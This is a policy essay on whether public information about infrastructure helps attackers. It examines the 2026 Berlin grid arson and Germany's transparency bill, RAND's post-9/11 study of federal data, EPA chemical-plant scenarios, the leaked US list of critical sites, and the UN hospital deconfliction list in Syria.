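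Whether public data could have helped the arsonists depends on what they needed to know. AG KRITIS, an independent group of experts on critical infrastructure, argues that power lines are no secret, since anyone walking through a city can find them without plans from the internet. A passer-by can certainly see pylons or a bridge full of cables, but not how many homes depend on the bridge or whether another route could replace it. Those facts made the bridge worth attacking, and a published network plan is more likely to reveal them than a walk is. People using the Vulkangruppe name had already burned power and telecommunications cables at another Berlin bridge in 2018 and railway cables in a shaft in 2019. So they had long known that cables are vulnerable where they run together, and public data could at most have helped them choose between such places.

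Giffey's suspicion is therefore plausible but unproven, and the national crime figures don't settle it. Police counted 121 politically motivated offences against energy facilities in 2022, 173 in 2023, 151 in 2024 and, provisionally, 146 in 2025. These numbers don't rise steadily, but they also don't separate power lines from other facilities or show how offenders chose their targets.

### Why grid data is public

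Much of this data is online because European and German rules require operators to publish grid expansion plans and figures on the grid's structure and operation, and require power plants to be listed in an official register. The main purpose is to support competition. Companies that want to trade electricity or connect a new plant need to know what the network can carry, and a network owner without competitors has little reason to tell them.

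Other information becomes public for different reasons, and the state has more power over some of it than over the rest. In *Veröffentlichung von Daten zu kritischer Infrastruktur (KRITIS) im Energie- und Telekommunikationssektor* (2026), the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) examined how far lawmakers could restrict this information. The table simplifies its findings.

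| Source of the information | Why it is public | Room to restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' market data and network plans | Competition and fair access to the grid | Often considerable, because EU directives rarely specify the exact data and allow exceptions for critical infrastructure |
| Plans displayed before a new line is approved | Neighbours can object, and officials learn of environmental harm in time | Very little, because restriction would defeat the purpose and EU law requires public participation |
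| Maps and collections by private people | Research and general use | Limited, because a ban needs a federal power to legislate and must respect fundamental rights |
| Official documents released on request | Citizens can check what the state does | Authorities can already refuse requests for sensitive documents |

A government could therefore cut back the official market data while private maps of the same lines stay online. Doing so might still help. A Berlin administrative court has rejected the argument that an authority must release infrastructure data because private collections already contain it, reasoning that official data is more reliable and so still deserves protection. This is a good point, because an attacker can use an official record to confirm a guess. It matters less for sites an attacker can visit, such as a bridge.

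Tiered access is a middle course between publishing data and withholding it. Germany's telecommunications atlas, the Infrastrukturatlas, is open only to people with a right to see it. A similar system for detailed grid data could also record who looked up which line.

The case for restricting data may become stronger as AI improves. BDK's *Wenn öffentliche staatliche Informationen zum Sicherheitsrisiko werden* (2026), a statement by an association of German criminal police officers, calls for a new approach to state transparency because of AI and hybrid threats. An attacker who once needed weeks to combine permits, plans and maps can now give much of that work to a model, which weakens the argument for publishing documents that are harmless alone. But AI also weakens the case for hiding official documents, because a model can search satellite images and private maps just as easily.

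Operators' calls for secrecy deserve some skepticism, because publication duties cost them money and expose them to regulators and competitors. Before the January attack, FNB Gas (2025), the association of gas pipeline operators, was already asking lawmakers to cut these duties, though it accepted that any cuts must fit the exceptions in European law.

### Why the grid failed despite its backups

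German engineers plan power networks by the n-1 rule, which requires that the failure of any single component not cause an outage. The Berlin network met this rule before both attacks, according to the Bundesregierung's *Stärkung der kritischen Energieinfrastruktur* (2026), a second government answer to Green members of parliament. It had parallel lines along the route of the pylons and across the cable bridge, but at each site they ran so close together that one attack cut them all.

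The rule works well when failures are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that two parallel cables are each out of service 1 per cent of the time. If their faults are unrelated, both are out at once 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if both cross the same bridge, the chance of losing both is at least the chance of a serious fire there, however reliable each cable is. Even if the operator added a third or fourth cable to the bridge, one arsonist could still disable them all.

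The government told parliament that the rule was never meant to protect completely against attacks, and that the blackout raises the question of whether the current interpretation is still up to date. The government is considering "georedundancy", which means placing a component and its backup far enough apart that one event can't destroy both. Network operators were also working on a paper about developing the rule, and expected to finish the paper in 2026.

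According to the same answer, nobody had reported the bridge to the federal government as a vulnerability before the fire, and the government knew only what the media had reported about how the bridge and the pylons had been protected. Companies that run the long-distance grid must analyse their weak points every two years, but companies that run local networks, such as Berlin's, must do so only on request. Defenders thus lacked the kind of list of weak points that politicians feared attackers could assemble, though a confidential list would be enough for defenders.

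### From the blackout to the bill

The blackout put politicians under pressure to act. After heavy criticism of his handling of the crisis, Berlin's mayor, Kai Wegner, dropped his plan to lead his party into the next election. On 29 January the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed the KRITIS-Dachgesetz, a law that requires critical infrastructure operators to assess risks and write plans for physical protection and crises. It also passed a resolution calling on the government to review, adjust and restrict transparency duties. Brandenburg's information commissioner, who chaired the conference of her German counterparts that year, warned against restrictions driven by political activism and argued that public data can often help build resilience (LDA Brandenburg, 2026).

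The state of Berlin acted first, adding ten exceptions to its own freedom-of-information law. According to heise online's *Transparency Under Fire*, the exceptions affect transport, energy, culture and finance and go far beyond protecting critical sites. Before the vote, FragDenStaat (2026), which helps people request official documents, objected that the old law already protected all security-relevant information.

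The argument widened at federal level on 2 July, when the governing parties agreed to give greater weight to critical infrastructure, counter-espionage and counter-terrorism in the federal freedom-of-information act, which gives people a right to documents held by federal authorities. They also wanted to black out officials' names and limit the right to individuals with a "legitimate interest". Members of the SPD, the junior coalition partner, opposed much of this.

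The interior ministry's bill, the Transparenz-Anpassungsgesetz ("transparency adjustment act"), became public on 5 November. Reuter (2026) reports in *Innenminister will Informationsfreiheit durch die Hintertür einschränken* that FragDenStaat reads the bill as removing information on energy, transport, finance, health, water, food, information technology and telecommunications from the act altogether. Article 2 changes the act, and other articles adjust duties to publish and provide information. In mid-November the bill was still a ministry draft, and outside groups were commenting on it. The cabinet has to adopt a draft before parliament can vote on it.

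The bill's full title gives its purpose as the "adequate protection" of critical infrastructure. The coalition's July paper refers to a complex threat from inside and outside the country, and government spokesman Stefan Kornelius cited a changed security situation and the danger to civil servants whose names become public. An internal ministry memo from February gave a secondary reason, that hostile states might one day flood authorities with automated or AI-written requests. Guarding against such overload is reasonable, but it is unrelated to preventing saboteurs from finding cables.

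### What the ministry conceded in court

Arne Semsrott, FragDenStaat's editor-in-chief, asked the interior ministry for evidence to support its security argument, then sought an urgent ruling from the Berlin administrative court. On 20 October FragDenStaat published his report that the ministry had admitted, only after the case had begun, that it had no such evidence. At least one news site repeated this.

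The ministry made a narrower claim in court. Faktenfackel's *IFG-Abschaffung* (2026), a fact-check of Semsrott's report, explains that in August the ministry told the judges it had no information within the scope of the questions beyond what it had emailed in July. It said this to avoid paying the costs of the case, since a ministry that had already answered would not have caused the lawsuit. The judges found that the July emails did not show this. The dispute had ended on 16 September because the questions had been answered by then, so the judges' order of 2 October decided only who should pay. They ordered the federal government to pay because the answer came only during the proceedings. They did not examine whether evidence for the security argument exists.

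When the magazine Stern asked the ministries for cases behind their security concerns, the interior ministry replied in July that it knew of none. The foreign, development and justice ministries gave the same answer, and no ministry named a case.

That is weak support for restricting requests, but it has little bearing on the industry's complaint about data that operators must publish without being asked. The ministries were answering questions about the freedom-of-information act, under which someone has to request a document. The arsonists could have used published network data even if nobody has ever misused a request, so the absence of cases counts much more against article 2 than against trimming the publication duties.

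### The objections

AG KRITIS makes a similar distinction in a statement on the bill, *Stellungnahme zum Gesetz zur Anpassung von Transparenz-, Veröffentlichungs- und Informationspflichten* (Atug, 2026). Atug supports the aim of protecting infrastructure but rejects article 2 as security through secrecy, which computer-security experts gave up on decades ago. He broadly welcomes articles 4 to 7 and asks only for more precise wording. The group's other spokesman, Johannes Rundfeldt, adds that a saboteur can find a substation without a formal request, while the press and parliament need one to learn whether anyone maintains it.

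The change could hide maintenance problems from the public. A report on neglected repairs reveals weaknesses to attackers, but it also lets voters and journalists press the owner to fix them, which is the benefit Shapiro and Siegel saw in publication. An authority can already refuse to release the parts of such a report that would help a saboteur. Removing the whole energy sector from the act would also hide contracts, budgets and correspondence with no bearing on security.

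Several organisations object to this breadth. In Reuter (2026), *Dobrindts Pläne sind „Angriff auf die Pressefreiheit“*, the office of the federal commissioner for data protection and freedom of information calls the exemption too sweeping and legally questionable. Netzwerk Recherche, an association of investigative journalists, points out that the act already has an exception for internal and external security. Danica Bensmail of the journalists' union dju says reporters on critical infrastructure already find records closed to them, and calls the bill an attack on press freedom. Almaz Teffera of Human Rights Watch argues that each exception for secrecy should need a clear justification. Timo Lange of the campaign group Lobbycontrol expects cronyism and mismanagement in public infrastructure to become harder to expose. By 10 November more than 685,000 people had signed a petition to keep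 the act.

Most of these critics have an interest in wide access to documents, just as operators have an interest in fewer duties. But parliament's research service agrees with their main factual claim, that authorities may already withhold sensitive data. The better argument for new rules is that officials often don't know how to prove that a document is sensitive, so they don't use the exceptions they have. A precise legal definition of security-relevant details would solve that problem without exempting whole sectors.

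### Redundancy and faster repair

The critics want the state to focus on limiting the effects of attacks. AG KRITIS gives priority to redundancy, so that damage to one part doesn't immediately interrupt the supply, and notes that natural disasters cause damage whether or not plans are public. Secrecy can at best stop some attackers, but a second supply route also helps after storms, floods and excavator accidents.

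A rough measure of an outage's harm is the number of customers cut off times the hours until their power returns. For the September attack this was at most 50,000 × 35 = 1.75 million customer-hours. Had the operator restored everyone within 24 hours, the maximum would have been 1.2 million, or 31 per cent less. Secrecy would have to prevent nearly one such attack in three to reduce harm as much on average, which seems unlikely where attackers can see the target for themselves.

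Speeding up repairs is harder than critics sometimes suggest. The government says the operator had adequate resources after both attacks, so larger stocks of spare parts might not have shortened the blackouts much. Crews may save more time by planning and practising temporary connections in advance. Emergency power can also limit the harm during repairs. In January the federal disaster relief agency THW ran 22 generators for hospitals, care homes and other users, and the government is now building up a national reserve of mobile power units.

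Separate cable routes would have done more in January, since burning one bridge would not have been enough to cut the power. They would not stop every group. The Vulkangruppe attacks of October 2011 were coordinated fires at several railway sites, and people who can do that can also burn two cable routes. Separation makes an attack harder to plan, but it also gives attackers a reason to find out which route backs up which. Secrecy can protect that kind of operational detail more easily than the position of a bridge. If a new line needs formal approval, though, the operator must display its plans to the public, and parliament's research service sees almost no room to change that.

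Nobody has shown what a second route would cost or save. The government told parliament it had no reliable figures for the economic damage from either blackout or the cost of repairing the grid. Burying a separate high-voltage line through a city is expensive and slow, so it probably makes sense only where one fire could cut power to tens of thousands of homes. To find those places, local operators would have to do the weak-point analyses that the law now requires only on request. They should keep the results confidential, but neither step requires closing the rest of the energy sector's files to the public.

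## United States infrastructure data after 11 September 2001

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, US federal agencies removed maps and descriptions of sensitive sites from their websites and from the public libraries that hold government documents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its technical books on nuclear power stations, and the Bureau of Reclamation closed a website with records of its dams. The US Geological Survey withdrew data on sources of drinking water, but a few states kept publishing the same data.

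RAND carried out the main study of these decisions, *Mapping the Risks* (2004), for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies maps to the military. The researchers found that officials had acted under time pressure and with little guidance. They identified 39 data sets that agencies had withdrawn or taken offline, and judged only four of them notably valuable to an attacker. They thought the removals might have been prudent at the time, but advised the agencies to review the other 35.

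### What an attacker needs to know

The researchers first devised hypothetical attacks on an infrastructure facility, a military base and a crowded cultural site. They based the attackers' motives and weapons on what real groups had done or could obtain. They then estimated the damage with standard military methods and worked out what information the attackers would need.

An attacker choosing a target needs to know what exists and where it is, and that information is plentiful. Planning the attack requires current details of the layout, weak points and guards, and little of that is public. The researchers expected attackers to get these details by watching the site, reading engineering textbooks and trade journals, or talking to people who knew that type of plant. Public maps therefore help attackers mostly with choosing a target, which is the easier part.

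Attackers who lack a fact can also choose another site, use a method that requires less information, or settle for less damage. RAND tested one such case by making the coordinates of a typical infrastructure target less and less accurate. Even when the coordinates were only as accurate as a medium-resolution image would give, a single strike had a better than 95 per cent chance of destroying the target.

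RAND concluded that withholding information would do little by itself, though it could support physical defences and spare capacity. RAND made an exception for weaknesses that are neither obvious nor widely known, such as a choke point in a power grid. The number of homes that depended on the Berlin cable bridge was this kind of information.

### The survey of 629 data sets

The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites to find out what location data the government was publishing. They found 465 programmes and offices, in 30 agencies, that offered it. From these they picked the 629 data sets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive facts about important sites, then narrowed them down.

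| RAND's judgement | Data sets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Seemed relevant to an attacker at first glance | 493 | 78% |
| Potentially useful after closer study | 36 | 6% |
| Potentially useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

The number of data sets marked as relevant fell most when targeting experts joined the review. Mapping specialists had made the first selection without considering what attackers need, and most of the data sets they marked only gave a location. The targeting experts asked whether each data set would help someone choose a site or plan an attack, and they thought most would help little or not at all.

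The researchers then searched more than 2,000 non-federal websites and collected over 300 alternative sources from companies, universities, states, campaign groups and hobbyists. They judged that 32 of the 36 useful data sets had at least some alternatives, although their ranking allowed for sources that were harder to reach or needed extra analysis. Some alternatives were better than the federal sources. The federal page on an oil platform off California gave its position and water depth, while a diving magazine described the currents around it and a television episode showed the inside. Beth Lachman, one of the researchers, says in Nextgov's *Rand* that the team considered some of the alternatives potentially more sensitive than the federal sources.

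Many of the more significant data sets were tools for searching and comparing sites. RAND thought that a user could reproduce most of them with simple analysis, but Bostrom's point about search suggests that this judgment understates their value to an attacker.

### RAND's three questions

RAND drew three questions for officials from this work: whether the information is useful to an attacker, whether the attacker could easily get it elsewhere, and whether withholding it would harm society more than it would improve security. Officials should ask them in that order, and need to consider the third only for data that are both useful to an attacker and hard to get elsewhere.

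One of RAND's examples is the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals that American factories release each year. Its entry for an oil refinery in Marcus Hook, Pennsylvania, gave the address and information about the chemicals that was too general and out of date to be much use in planning an attack. The address was also in an online phone directory, the owner's website had a picture and production details, and a security magazine described the guards. The inventory therefore fails the first two tests, and officials have no security reason to withhold it. Withholding it would also harm residents, who use the data to prepare for emergencies and to press companies to pollute less.

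The Bureau of Reclamation's records of the Grand Coulee Dam in Washington State are a harder case. They described the dam's internal features in detail, which could help an attacker. Tourist guides gave the dam's location and a cyclist had posted photographs from a visit, but most other sources were less technical, and the technical detail available elsewhere was limited and harder to obtain. The decision then depends on how much restricting the records would harm the people who use them. The main users were engineers, companies and universities, who could apply for a password, so the harm would probably be small. Restricting maps of the land that would flood if a dam failed would do more harm, because the people living there need them.

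RAND could not answer the third question with numbers because it found no accepted way to estimate the value of public access. Officials may also answer that question badly. In RAND's interviews, many security managers wanted to restrict as much as possible, even where that would not improve security, because they worried about public confidence. Shapiro and Siegel similarly thought that political backlash would make officials too secretive.

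### How far to trust the 1 per cent

The finding that fewer than 1 per cent of the data sets had notable value relies on expert judgement. RAND did not publish the imagined attacks in detail, so outsiders can't check how well they support the rankings. Three of the four data sets that ranked highest were already offline or behind passwords, and the researchers ranked them from descriptions alone. The percentage also counts every data set equally, although one plan of a national choke point could matter more than many maps.

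However, the sample probably makes federal data look more dangerous than it was, because the researchers chose the data sets that seemed most sensitive. The study's short summary, *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), concludes that sensitive public data "may be scarce" but doesn't rule out that attackers could exploit what exists.

The study is also more than twenty years old. Anyone can now view detailed satellite images for free, so a site's location is even easier to find elsewhere than it was in 2002. But RAND did not examine what an attacker could learn by combining data sets, and automated search and AI agents have since made combining them much easier.

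### Worst-case scenarios for chemical plants

Congress had already faced the problem of combined data in 1999. After the 1984 gas disaster in Bhopal, India, and several large American accidents, it had ordered the most dangerous chemical plants to write risk management plans. Each plan includes accident scenarios that estimate how far a release could spread and how many people live within that distance. About 15,000 plants submitted plans to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA expected informed residents to press the plants to become safer, and it designed the plans to be published on the internet.

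The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) objected that posting the data would let anyone in the world search anonymously for the best targets. In Route Fifty's *EPA faces Web impasse* (1999), an FBI terrorism official warned that the consequences could be disastrous. EPA put the plans online without the scenarios, but people could still request the scenarios in electronic form under the Freedom of Information Act and could then have posted the files. Congress closed this gap for at least a year with *Public Law 106–40* (1999), which also ordered the government to assess the terrorism risk of posting the scenarios and the safety benefits of disclosing them.

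The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) concluded that terrorists might well try to cause a chemical release, and that the scenarios would offer them "one-stop shopping" for the best targets. It considered anonymous internet access the most dangerous way to publish the scenarios.

The evidence for this was limited. Critics pointed out that the assessment cited no successful terrorist attack on an American industrial plant. The Department of Justice and EPA replied in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000) that attackers had caused large releases in Bosnia and that police had foiled two recent plots in the United States. But the American plotters had personal knowledge of the plants they targeted, so they probably would not have needed a database. The stronger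 argument was that no comparable collection existed. Some plants had published their figures in summaries and a skilled person could calculate others, but nobody could sort all 15,000 plants by the number of people at risk.

EPA's evidence for the benefits of disclosure was also indirect. In the Toxics Release Inventory, factories that newspapers had named as the worst polluters later cut their emissions more than others. Industry critics replied that economic incentives and other regulations had driven the cuts. Large polluters may also have had more room to improve, although EPA found the same pattern among lower-emission factories with bad press. The comparison makes it plausible that publicity prompts companies to act, but preventing rare accidents is different from cutting routine emissions.

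The two departments admitted they could not estimate how many deaths either policy would prevent or cause. They decided against posting the scenarios mainly because the terrorism risk would begin at once, while the safety benefits would take time, and because a deliberate release could be far worse than an accident.

### Reading rooms, and what residents lost

The August 2000 rule set up at least 50 federal reading rooms, where the public can read the scenarios on paper. According to EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, visitors may take notes but not make copies, and may see the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, located anywhere in the country. People can also enter an address online to find out whether a release from at least one plant might reach it.

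The monthly limit suits the danger the government had identified. At ten a month, someone who wanted all 15,000 scenarios would need 1,500 months, or 125 years, while most residents would need only one month to see every plant that threatens their home. An attacker who already has a shortlist of ten plants could also compare them in one month, so the limit protects the collection much better than it protects any one plant.

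But residents lost the easy access that EPA thought important. They may have to travel to another city to use a reading room, and they can't compare a local plant with dozens of similar ones to see whether it is unusually dangerous. Journalists can't build a national ranking that might embarrass the operators of the worst plants. EPA had found that people seldom used an earlier set of chemical records, partly because they had to request them from local committees. Critics argued that the reading rooms would create the same obstacle.

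Emergency workers lost less access, because the law let officials use the scenarios for their work. But EPA and FBI's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), a fact sheet on the law, explains that the law barred officials from disclosing the scenarios to the public. The rule of 2000 relaxed this by letting local emergency committees and fire departments show residents the scenarios for nearby plants. These groups still can't hand out copies, which makes it harder to explain why a neighbourhood might need to evacuate.

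In 2024 EPA strengthened the wider safety programme. Among other things, plants would have to give information about their chemicals and past accidents, on request, to people living or working within six miles. EPA also put a searchable map of the plans online, without the scenarios, but took it down in 2025. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in February, would change many of the 2024 provisions, including those on information for the public. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) wrote in August that the comment period had closed and that it expected a final rule later in the year.

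In *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research*, a comment for a network of researchers and non-profit workers, Chernila and Pacenza (2026) accuse EPA of ignoring threats to communities and the suppression of information. Gross (2026) reports in *Chemical Accidents Are on the Rise as Trump Proposes Weakening Regulations* that chemical accidents that hurt or killed people have become nearly 50 per cent more common in recent years. That makes information more valuable to residents, but secrecy about the scenarios probably didn't cause the rise, since the restrictions date from 1999. The 2026 proposal amends a different part of the regulations from the one that created the reading rooms, which remain open.

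### The leaked list of critical foreign sites

In a February 2009 diplomatic cable, the State Department asked American embassies to help update a secret inventory of foreign sites whose loss would seriously harm the United States. WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, released the cable in December 2010. The sites listed included landing points of undersea cables, a cobalt mine in Congo and an insulin plant in Denmark.

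State Department spokesman P.J. Crowley said the release amounted to giving a target list to groups like al-Qaeda. WikiLeaks replied that the cable gave no exact locations, security measures or vulnerabilities. The cable mostly lacked the details that RAND had found scarce and necessary for planning an attack, but it revealed which sites Washington considered critical. That added little information about a famous oil terminal and more about a factory that few people outside its industry would have recognised as important.

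No government has publicly traced an attack to the list. Attackers have struck listed sites, but that doesn't show they used the list. Drones and missiles badly damaged one of them, the Abqaiq oil-processing plant in Saudi Arabia, in September 2019. Al-Qaeda had already attacked the plant in February 2006, almost five years before the leak.

### What an absence of attacks can show

A lack of attacks does not show that a public list is harmless or that secrecy works, because attackers may have been too few or too weak to use the list, or may not have wanted to attack the hidden sites. For American chemical plants, the government never posted the full set of scenarios, so there is no period of open access to compare with the years of restriction.

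When attacks are rare, their absence is also weak evidence that publishing a list does not raise the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a group of sites has a 1 per cent chance of an attack each year and that publishing a list doubles it to 2 per cent. The chance of sixteen years without an attack, about the time since the 2010 leak, would be 0.99¹⁶ = 85 per cent if the list had no effect and 0.98¹⁶ = 72 per cent if it doubled the risk. Someone who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after sixteen years without an attack, still put the chance that the list doubled the risk at about 46 per cent.

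The same sixteen years without an attack would be strong evidence against a large effect. If the list had raised the yearly chance of an attack to 20 per cent, a gap that long would happen only about 3 per cent of the time. A long period without attacks can therefore rule out the claim that a list will lead to frequent attacks, but not a small increase in risk. For a chemical plant near a large city, even a small increase could outweigh the benefits of publication.

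## Syria's list of hospitals shared with the warring parties

Attacks on American chemical plants are too rare to show how a list affects the risk. In Syria's civil war, which began in 2011, aircraft bombed hospitals so often that an effect should be easier to see. The United Nations (UN) ran a deconfliction list there, which gave warring parties the coordinates of protected sites so that they would not strike them. Among the recipients was Russia, whose air force was bombing rebel areas in support of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. Aid workers came to suspect that the Russian and Syrian governments were using the list to find hospitals to bomb.

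### What the law already required

Hospitals had legal protection whether or not they joined the list. Under the Geneva Conventions, which every state has signed, armies may not attack a hospital, no matter who runs it or which side's wounded it treats. It loses this protection only if somebody uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, such as storing ammunition or sheltering healthy fighters. A hospital may post guards with light weapons without losing protection.

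Even then, an attacker must first give a warning and, where possible, time to act on it. The Century Foundation (2019), an American think tank, explains that the only exception is urgent self-defence, such as when soldiers come under fire from a hospital's windows. Hospitals do not have to display a red cross or red crescent, and many in rebel areas had taken theirs down for fear of attracting bombs.

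The list therefore gave hospitals no new rights. It could only change what the warring parties knew and what others could later prove those parties had known.

### How a hospital got on the list

The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, started the system in 2014, when a US-led coalition began bombing Islamic State in Syria. Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities* reprints the UN's description of how the system worked in the spring of 2019.

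To take part, an aid organisation filled in a form with a site's coordinates, declared that they were correct and agreed that OCHA could pass them on. OCHA forwarded the information unchanged, without checking the coordinates or whether the site was a hospital. The intended recipients were military contacts in the coalition, Russia and Turkey, plus the American and Russian chairs of a diplomatic group on Syria. OCHA sent nothing to the rebels. It also sent nothing directly to the Syrian government, because it expected Russia to pass the information on.

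OCHA usually asked the recipients to confirm that they had received the coordinates, but the rules did not require it. The rules also did not cover what would happen if somebody bombed a listed site. After September 2019, OCHA plotted each location on a map, sent the map back to the organisation for confirmation, and gave the entry a reference number.

The Syrian list was fairly short. By late 2018 it had 778 sites, according to a count that The Century Foundation cites, while a similar UN list for Yemen had 64,000.

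### Why some hospitals joined and others refused

Hospital coordinates are usually shared to prevent mistakes, because a pilot who knows that a building is a clinic can avoid it. They are also shared so that, if the clinic is attacked, there is proof that the attacker knew what it was.

By 2018 few doctors in rebel areas thought that hospitals were being hit mainly by mistake. On 12 March that year the Syrian American Medical Society (SAMS), a charity that runs and supports hospitals, and 11 other groups shared the coordinates of 60 health facilities. SAMS (2018) called this a "last-resort decision" after seven years of attacks for which nobody had been held accountable. It expected more attacks, but hoped that the list would deter some of them and that the UN would investigate the rest. It said that the staff of each facility had agreed to share the coordinates.

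Others felt they had less choice. Munzer al-Khalil, who headed the health authority in the rebel-held province of Idlib, told the New York Times that many donors would not support a facility unless it joined. Aid groups described similar pressure from UN officials.

Some medical providers refused to share their locations. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières decided in 2016 to stop giving Syria and Russia the locations of the facilities it supported. Hamza al-Khatib, who ran the last hospital in besieged Aleppo, asked whether the UN would blame Russia if he added his hospital to the list and Russia then bombed it. A UN representative would not promise that, so he did not share the hospital's coordinates, and he believes this is why it survived.

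### What the Board of Inquiry found

At the end of July 2019, ten members of the UN Security Council asked Secretary-General António Guterres why the UN had not investigated 14 attacks on such sites. He announced a Board of Inquiry two days later and gave it seven incidents in north-west Syria to examine. The Board dropped one, a strike on a hospital, because the hospital was neither on the list nor supported by the UN.

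The Syrian government did not answer the Board's requests to visit the sites, so the investigators relied on satellite images, witnesses and aid groups. They made no legal findings, and the UN published only a summary of their 185-page report. For four incidents, the summary in Hamza's case study gives who received the coordinates and the Board's view of who was responsible.

| Site and date (2019) | Recipients of the coordinates | What happened | Who the Board thought responsible |
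|---|---|---|---|
| Rakaya health centre, 3 May | Russia | An explosion about 15 metres away put the centre out of service | Syrian government, "highly probable" |
| Kafr Nabutha health centre, 7 May | Russia | The building suffered damage during a government offensive | Syrian government and its allies, "plausible" |
| Nayrab refugee camp, 14 May | The coalition and Turkey | Projectiles killed 11 people | Rebels or the jihadist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, "probable" |
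| Ariha child protection centre, 28 July | Russia | An air strike two or three metres away brought down the front of the building | Syrian government, its allies or both, "highly probable" |

The Board also thought it highly probable that the government or its allies had struck a surgical hospital in Kafr Nobol (UN News, 2020), but said it lacked the evidence for a conclusive finding.

OCHA had given Russia accurate coordinates for Rakaya, Kafr Nabutha and Ariha, so Russia can't easily claim it didn't know where the buildings were. The Board could not establish whether Russia had passed the coordinates to Syria. The refugee camp's most likely attackers, by contrast, never received the list, so it could not have prevented even an honest mistake by them.

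The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* (2020) criticises the Board for not asking whether the list had helped the attackers. The criticism is fair, because the Board's remit included ways to prevent further attacks, and it recommended giving the coordinates to more parties, including the Syrian government, without first finding out how the existing recipients had used them.

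### How many listed hospitals did attackers hit?

Physicians for Human Rights, an American organisation that requires three independent sources for each incident, keeps the fullest public record of attacks on health facilities across the whole war. By February 2020 it had confirmed 595 attacks on at least 350 facilities (*UN Probe into Syrian Hospital Attacks “Doomed from the Start”*, 2020). It attributes 90 per cent of the attacks to the Syrian government and its allies.

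Counts that require strict proof miss many attacks. SAMS's *A Heavy Price to Pay* (2022) records 674 incidents from 2015 to 2021, based on reports from the charity's own staff. When SAMS compared these with 565 incidents recorded by Physicians for Human Rights, only 162 appeared in both sets, so together they cover 1,077 separate incidents.

Neither total separates listed from unlisted hospitals. The UN did not publish the list, so two efforts to count attacks on listed sites had to reconstruct part of it. A 2019 New York Times investigation, reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat as *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria*, identified 182 listed sites from five aid groups' data and other groups' public statements. Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them (about 15 per cent), all hospitals or clinics, in the roughly eight months since April 2019. SAMS counted 27 direct attacks on 22 listed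 facilities, about 8 per cent of the 288 health facilities that had registered since March 2018.

The percentages differ partly because the newspaper counted any damage and SAMS counted only direct hits. The newspaper's sample may also contain too many bombed sites, because aid groups were more likely to announce that a site was on the list if it had just been bombed. After 2018, SAMS recorded only attacks on its own facilities, so it would have missed later attacks on many of the 288.

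Even a perfect count of this kind would not show the effect of listing without a comparison with similar unlisted hospitals, and nobody seems to have published one. The comparison would need the full list and the date each site joined, and it would have to account for each site's size and distance from the fighting.

Outsiders disagree about which sites were listed. A SAMS official gave The Century Foundation a record of 25 attacks in the spring of 2019 and marked ten as attacks on listed facilities. The strike on Rakaya is among the other 15, although the Board found that OCHA had sent Russia the site's coordinates in January. SAMS's table of listed facilities includes al-Fardous hospital, west of Aleppo. But in *To share or not to share?* (Abyad, 2020), an employee of the group that supported the hospital says it had refused to share its location.

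### Did the list guide the bombing?

Several people close to the system thought, or at least feared, that the list helped attackers find hospitals. Al-Khalil said that sharing the coordinates had led to more bombing and made it more precise. In May 2019 the head of OCHA, Mark Lowcock, asked the Security Council why anybody running a hospital would hand over its location if the attackers were using it to find the target. He also pointed out that many listed sites that were not hospitals had escaped attack, which shows only that the attackers were choosing hospitals, something they could have done with or without the list.

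Attackers were hitting hospitals more than a year before the 12 groups shared their coordinates, which is strong evidence that the list did not start the bombing. HuffPost's *Almost Every Hospital In Opposition-Held Syria Was Attacked Last Year* reported a survey of 107 medical facilities in rebel areas at the end of 2016, which found that every one had been hit that year, on average three times. *Determining the scope of attacks on health in four governorates of Syria* (Haar, Risko and colleagues, 2018) analysed 200 attacks that SAMS staff recorded in 2016.

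SAMS recorded 61 incidents in January and February 2018, when government forces were attacking the rebel enclave of Eastern Ghouta near Damascus. From May 2018 to April 2019, after the 12 groups had joined, it recorded between two and six a month. The number rose to 29 in May 2019, just after the government began an offensive in Idlib.

So the attacks rose and fell with the ground war. In *Exploring relationships between conflict intensity, forced displacement, and healthcare attacks*, Tarnas, Hamze and colleagues (2024) also found that attacks on health care in 22 Syrian districts from 2016 to 2022 were significantly associated with other fighting in the same week. But once an offensive had begun, commanders could still have used coordinates from the list, received a year earlier, to decide which buildings to hit.

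Attackers often had easier ways to find hospitals. Hassan Rabea, who managed a large hospital in Idlib city, told Abyad that its location was no secret and that sharing it made "very little difference". Surveillance aircraft were constantly overhead, and a steady stream of ambulances and patients is visible from the air. Al-Sakhour hospital in Aleppo was a known Red Cross facility before the war, and SAMS recorded 19 attacks on it within two years. Listing a hospital like that probably gave attackers almost no new information.

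It may have been larger for small clinics and for those that had moved into basements and caves. Eight of the 22 listed facilities in SAMS's table were primary health centres. If the list guided any strikes, they were most likely on places like these, but nobody has shown that it did.

Errors in the list offer a more direct test of whether it guided attackers. The New York Times found that the list placed one hospital bombed in May 2019 about 765 metres too far north, at an unrelated building. The listed position of a health centre involved in a strike that November was about 240 metres off. Attackers aiming at the listed coordinates would have hit something else, so they must have had another source for the exact position. They could still have learned from the list that there was a hospital nearby.

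A bomb that fell on an empty field that only the list described as a hospital would be much stronger evidence, because the attacker would almost certainly have been using the list. One aid group discovered that it had submitted wrong locations for 14 of its 19 sites, so an investigator could compare those 14 points with satellite images of bomb craters. No such check appears to have been published.

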